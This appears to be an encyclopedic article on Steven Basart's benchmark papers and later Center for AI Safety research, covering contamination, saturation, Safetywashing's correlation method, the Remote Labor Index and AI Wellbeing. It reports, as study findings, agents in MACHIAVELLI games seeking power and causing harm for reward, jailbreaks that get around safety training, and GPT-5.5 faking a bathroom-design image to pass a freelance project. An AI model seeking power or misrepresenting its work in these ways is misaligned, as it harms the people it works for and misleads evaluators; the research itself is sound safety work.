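Some problems had only two or three test cases, so a wrong program could pass by luck. Hendrycks and colleagues checked by hand the 18 such problems that GPT-Neo had passed and found that nine of the programs were wrong. They considered this a minor flaw because it affected less than 1% of the problems with so few test cases. But GPT-Neo's strict accuracy of 1.12% amounts to only about 56 solved problems. If the nine wrong programs were among them, about one in six of its apparent solutions was wrong.

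### Test questions in training data

All four benchmarks drew at least partly on public websites. As with the image tests, a model may therefore have trained on the test itself, a problem researchers call contamination.

The MMLU team looked for signs that GPT-3 had memorised the test questions. Memorised text is highly predictable to a model, so if memorisation had raised the scores, GPT-3 should have done better in subjects whose questions were more predictable to it. It did somewhat worse in them, with correlations of −0.43 without examples in the prompt and −0.56 with them. This is fairly good evidence against widespread memorisation by GPT-3. But the comparison uses averages for whole subjects, so it can't rule out memorisation of individual questions, and it doesn't apply to later models. Hendrycks and colleagues also promised a list of their sources, to make it less likely that future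 models would be trained on the questions.

Faulty questions are another way to check for memorisation, since a model that works out the answer should disagree with a wrong key. Gema and colleagues found that models did as well or better on the faulty questions in professional law and formal logic as on the sound ones, possibly because they had memorised the key. The law result is weaker evidence, because many of those questions are faulty in not specifying US law, and a model that assumed US law would match the key anyway. Land looks for contamination across benchmarks in a similar way, by identifying models that agree with labels suspected to be wrong.

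For APPS, the team filtered GPT-2's extra training data to remove code that might overlap with the problems, but GPT-Neo's training data wasn't filtered this way. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that memorisation couldn't explain all of the results, because accuracy fell as the problems got harder. This argument is only partly convincing, since solutions to easy problems may also be more common online.

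### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. In 2025, *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* described MMLU's high school mathematics questions as saturated. The errors in MMLU also make high scores on the full test hard to interpret. If 6.49% of the questions are faulty, a model that gets every sound question right could score from about 93.5% to 100%.

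Researchers still use versions of MMLU. *Jais 3* (2026) tests an Arabic language model on MMLU questions in five Arabic dialects, after removing 6.0% of them as faulty. Hendrycks and others, not including Basart, published a harder test of general knowledge, Humanity's Last Exam, in January 2025. That test also needed an audit, and *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) reports that a later version separates verified questions from revised and uncertain ones.

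MATH is almost certainly saturated too. *MathNet* (2026) has 30,676 olympiad-level problems, most of them harder than those in MATH. In April 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.4% on it and GPT-5 scored 69.3%, and stronger models have come out since. The forecast of 10³⁵ parameters depended on methods staying the same, but they changed. Today's reasoning models do better when they write out their steps, while GPT-2 did worse.

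Progress on APPS began within months. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced OpenAI's Codex, which solved 4.14% of the introductory problems with one attempt each and 25% with a thousand. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), a survey, lists a 2023 method that used GPT-4 to solve 71.1% of the introductory problems and 23.3% of the competition problems. Another method, from 2024, solved about 70% overall. Today's models would probably do much better, but without recent scores it is uncertain whether APPS is fully saturated. Newer tests such as SWE-Bench require models to repair existing software. Researchers who added test cases to SWE-Bench found that it had accepted incorrect repairs, a weakness it shares with APPS.

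It is also unclear how the models of late 2026 would score on ETHICS. Of the four benchmarks, only ETHICS is on the Center for AI Safety's list of papers. The list also includes a newer test, MoReBench (October 2025), which evaluates a model's moral reasoning as well as its verdict. Basart is not an author of MoReBench.

### Basart's part in the four papers

Basart is third of seven authors on both the ETHICS and MMLU papers, fifth of eight on the MATH paper and second of eleven on the APPS paper. He is listed as an equal contributor only on the APPS paper, with Hendrycks. On the ETHICS paper, the listed equal contributors are Hendrycks and Collin Burns.

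None of the four papers states who did what, so Basart's individual share is not documented. The APPS paper comes closest. It says that the student authors collected all the data between late 2020 and early 2021, and Basart, then a doctoral student, was probably one of them.

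## Papers written at the Center for AI Safety, 2022 to 2026

Most of the papers Basart co-wrote at CAIS are about how language models behave, whereas his earlier benchmarks mainly tested what they know. Four papers from 2023 and 2024 presented ways to measure or change that behaviour. A fifth, from July 2024, examined whether safety tests measure safety.

### Conduct, internal states and misuse

MACHIAVELLI (April 2023) tests AI agents in 134 text adventure games, in which the agent chooses what a character does next. Agents trained only to earn the games' rewards tended to cause more harm and seek more power, and steering them towards ethical conduct usually reduced the reward they earned. Basart is fifth of ten authors.

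*Representation Engineering* (October 2023), on which Basart is 16th of 21 authors, describes how to read and steer a model's internal states. Researchers run a model on contrasting prompts, such as an instruction to be honest and an instruction to lie, and find the direction in which its internal activity differs. They can then monitor activity along that direction, or shift it to make the model's answers more honest.

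HarmBench (February 2024) is a common test of whether models refuse harmful requests, even when faced with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Earlier studies used different requests and scoring rules, so their results were hard to compare. Basart is ninth of 12 authors.

WMDP (March 2024), on which Basart is 44th of 54 authors, has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that serve as a proxy measure of a model's hazardous knowledge. The team also introduced a method for removing such knowledge by retraining a model to scramble its internal activity on hazardous texts and preserve it on ordinary ones.

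### How *Safetywashing* scores a benchmark

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how many safety benchmarks allow developers to present progress in general ability as progress in safety, the practice the title refers to. For example, a developer could train a larger model, report its better score on a truthfulness test and advertise it as safer, without having done anything specifically for safety.

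According to the paper's contributions note, Basart and Ren, its equal first authors, led the technical work and did most of the engineering. Hendrycks contributed the idea and wrote the sections of opposing arguments, and Ren, Adam Khoja and Mantas Mazeika wrote the rest.

The team collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH. They rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. Principal component analysis then found the weighted sum of the 12 scores on which the models differed most. That sum is a model's capabilities score:

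Capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's rescaled score on the first benchmark and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. The resulting single score captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, and the older, smaller Llama-2 7B scored −1.86.

Finally, the team compared the capabilities scores with the results on each safety benchmark, reversing scales where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. They used the Spearman correlation, which depends only on how the models rank. It is 100% if both sets of scores give the same ranking and −100% if the rankings are opposite.

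An invented example with five models and two ability tests shows the calculation:

| Model | Ability test 1 | Ability test 2 | Capabilities score | Truthfulness quiz | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | −2.0 | 35 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 30 | −0.5 | 50 | 80 |
| C | 40 | 50 | 0.0 | 45 | 40 |
| D | 60 | 40 | 0.5 | 60 | 50 |
| E | 70 | 60 | 2.0 | 80 | 70 |

The first test has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 14.1, so model E's 70 becomes (70 − 50)/14.1, or about 1.41. Its 60 on the second test, where the mean is 40, also becomes 1.41. With two positively correlated tests, the analysis gives each a weight of 1/√2, and E's capabilities score is (1.41 + 1.41)/√2, or about 2.0.

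For n models without ties, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The quiz puts the models in the same order as the capabilities score except that B and C change places. Σd² is therefore 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, or 90%. For the jailbreak test, Σd² is 22 and ρ is −10%. A developer could expect a more capable model to do better on the quiz, but not on the jailbreak test.

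### Which safety benchmarks tracked ability

To judge what counts as a high correlation, Ren and colleagues correlated the ability benchmarks with one another and got 67.5% on average. They called anything below 40% low. A safety benchmark with a correlation near 67.5% adds little that an ability benchmark doesn't already measure. About half of the safety benchmarks tracked ability closely.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities score |
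|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Predicts common moral judgements | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids popular misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives replies that a model acting as judge rates highly | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
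| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 28.5% |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resists the jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Does less harm in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

The safety benchmarks included QuALITY and GPQA, which researchers had used to study scalable oversight, the supervision of models that know more than their supervisors.

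Two of Basart's earlier datasets, ETHICS and ImageNet-A, did badly. ETHICS is near the top of the table, and among image classifiers, ImageNet-A had a correlation of 97.9% with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Ren and colleagues thought ImageNet-A may have measured something distinct in older models. Resistance to tiny, deliberate pixel changes still measured something distinct, with a correlation of −41.8%.

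The choice of metric can also matter more than the topic being measured. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Root mean square calibration error had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy on MMLU, while the Brier score, which is also used to measure calibration, had a 95.5% correlation. The Brier score adds the squared calibration error to a second term that shrinks as accuracy rises. For a perfectly calibrated model that is always 90% confident, the second term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, while for one that is always 60% confident, it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

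Ren and colleagues counted the negative correlations as low because a developer can't improve those scores just by building a more capable model. But WMDP scores track ability about as closely as ETHICS scores do, in the opposite direction, because WMDP is a knowledge test on which right answers count against the model. The correlations nearer zero are imprecise. With 26 models, several of them from the same families, a correlation of 30% in either direction could easily be due to chance.

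### Can a correlated benchmark still measure safety?

A benchmark can correlate with general ability and still measure something that matters for safety. For example, a model that repeats medical myths can hurt people, and if a more capable model repeats fewer of them, that harm falls.

Ren and colleagues accepted that a benchmark correlated with capabilities may measure a real safety property. They argued that such a property will probably improve as models become more capable, so safety researchers should work on problems that would otherwise remain or get worse. They added that greater capability doesn't make a model safer overall, because it also brings more of the knowledge that WMDP tests.

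This is a good argument about where to direct research. It is less useful for deciding whether to release a particular model, because a correlation shows only how models rank, and even the best of them may not be good enough. It also depends on the trend continuing in future models.

Another possible defence is to compare safety methods on one fixed model, so that differences in ability can't affect the result. Ren and colleagues replied that such norms rarely last once a benchmark becomes popular. Their example was BBQ, a test of social bias. Google DeepMind had reported scores on one part of it as a safety result, although that part, which has a correlation of 76.8%, is a reading exercise that BBQ's creators included for comparison.

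The paper's broadest conclusion was that alignment theory, which reasons from imagined future risks down to research problems, is a "counterproductive paradigm" for choosing what to study. This conclusion has weaker support than the recommendation that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with ability. For most of the research areas, the paper presents verbal arguments for and against alongside the correlations, but Hendrycks wrote both sides, and nobody tested how well alignment theorists could have predicted the correlations.

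### The Remote Labor Index

In October 2025, CAIS and the data company Scale AI released *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can complete paid freelance projects from start to finish. Basart is seventh of 47 authors, directly after the six who share first authorship.

The team began with the 64 job categories on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They excluded physical work, work whose results take months to appear, and projects that require talking to the client. They recruited 358 freelancers and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work, which included the brief, the input files and the finished product. The team cut 550 samples to 240 projects, a few of them from outside Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half had taken a professional more than 11.5 hours, and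 the median price was $200.

Three evaluators compared each agent's work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the majority said yes. Manus had the highest rate at release, 2.5%, or about six projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 2.1%, GPT-5 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. Manus's successful projects were worth $1,720 out of $143,991, so it mostly succeeded on cheap ones. Common failures included corrupted files and unfinished work, such as an eight-second video for a project that required eight minutes.

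The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but a high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show that they judged well, because evaluators who rejected everything would have agreed every time. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work improved.

By July 2026 the rates were much higher. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of the rise probably came from a better test set-up. Agents now had up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticised their work and sent it back for revision. The spending limit per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two, up from $30 in the original tests, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

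The Center for AI Safety still uses human evaluators because the automated judge it built was too lenient with GPT-5.5. The center had adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on older models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the share that human evaluators passed. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, and a judge had to open the 3D file to see that the model itself was crude and misshapen.

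The latest rates, from November 2026, are 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic figures cited in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026). The number of acceptable projects by the best agent rose from about six to about 99 in just over a year.

Even a very high rate wouldn't mean that AI could replace freelancers entirely. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. Much of a freelancer's job is finding out what the client wants, which the benchmark doesn't test.

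### AI Wellbeing

*AI Wellbeing* (April 2026) examines whether language models' expressions of pleasure and pain reflect anything consistent. It deals with "functional" pleasure and pain, meaning states that affect a model's behaviour as pleasure and pain affect a person's, whether or not the model feels anything. Basart is tenth of 20 authors in the project's citation, while CAIS lists 21.

Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes the method in detail before criticising it. The team gave a model two transcripts of conversations, laid out as if the model had taken part in them, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". Across 56 models, they collected such choices for conversations, images and audio clips. They then gave each experience a mean value μ and a spread σ that best fitted the model's choices. In a standard model of this kind, the probability of choosing A over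 B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If A has a mean of 0.7, B has a mean of −1.6 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose A about 95% of the time.

The team also asked models to rate single experiences from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, these ratings correlated with the values from the paired choices at 0.47 on average. The main finding was that such measures agreed more closely in larger models. The team estimated a zero point between good and bad experiences, and found that models tried to end bad ones when they could. In *AI Wellbeing*, creative work scored +1.32 and coding +0.70, while tedious tasks scored −0.33 and jailbreak attempts −1.63. Larger models scored as less happy than smaller ones from the same company.

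Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, argues that these results don't separate pleasure and pain from preferences, value judgements or role-play. A model could rank a jailbreak attempt last because it was trained to refuse jailbreaks, or because it predicts that a helpful assistant would dislike them. Either would also explain why it ends the conversation. Closer agreement in larger models doesn't rule out role-play, since a more capable model may play the same character more consistently.

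Evidence from the models' internal activity is similarly limited. For 12 models, the team trained a simple program to predict the choices from that activity. It was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the values fitted to the choices themselves. The team concluded that the measure was more than an artefact of the output text. But whatever produces the choices must leave some trace in the model's activity, and it could be a preference or a judgement rather than a pleasure.

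The team's best answer may be its experiments with "euphorics", inputs optimised only to win the paired choices. These inputs also raised the models' ratings of their own happiness and made their replies more positive, which suggests a shared cause. Some euphorics were images that look like noise to people, so their effect can't come from anything a person would find cheerful. But the models described these images as kittens, hearts and smiley faces, and cheerful content may be enough to produce cheerful replies.

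*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) defends this kind of research on practical grounds. It argues that states that work like welfare are relevant to safety because they would affect a model's behavior whether or not the model is conscious. The paper proposes three tests for when researchers are justified in attributing such a state to a model.
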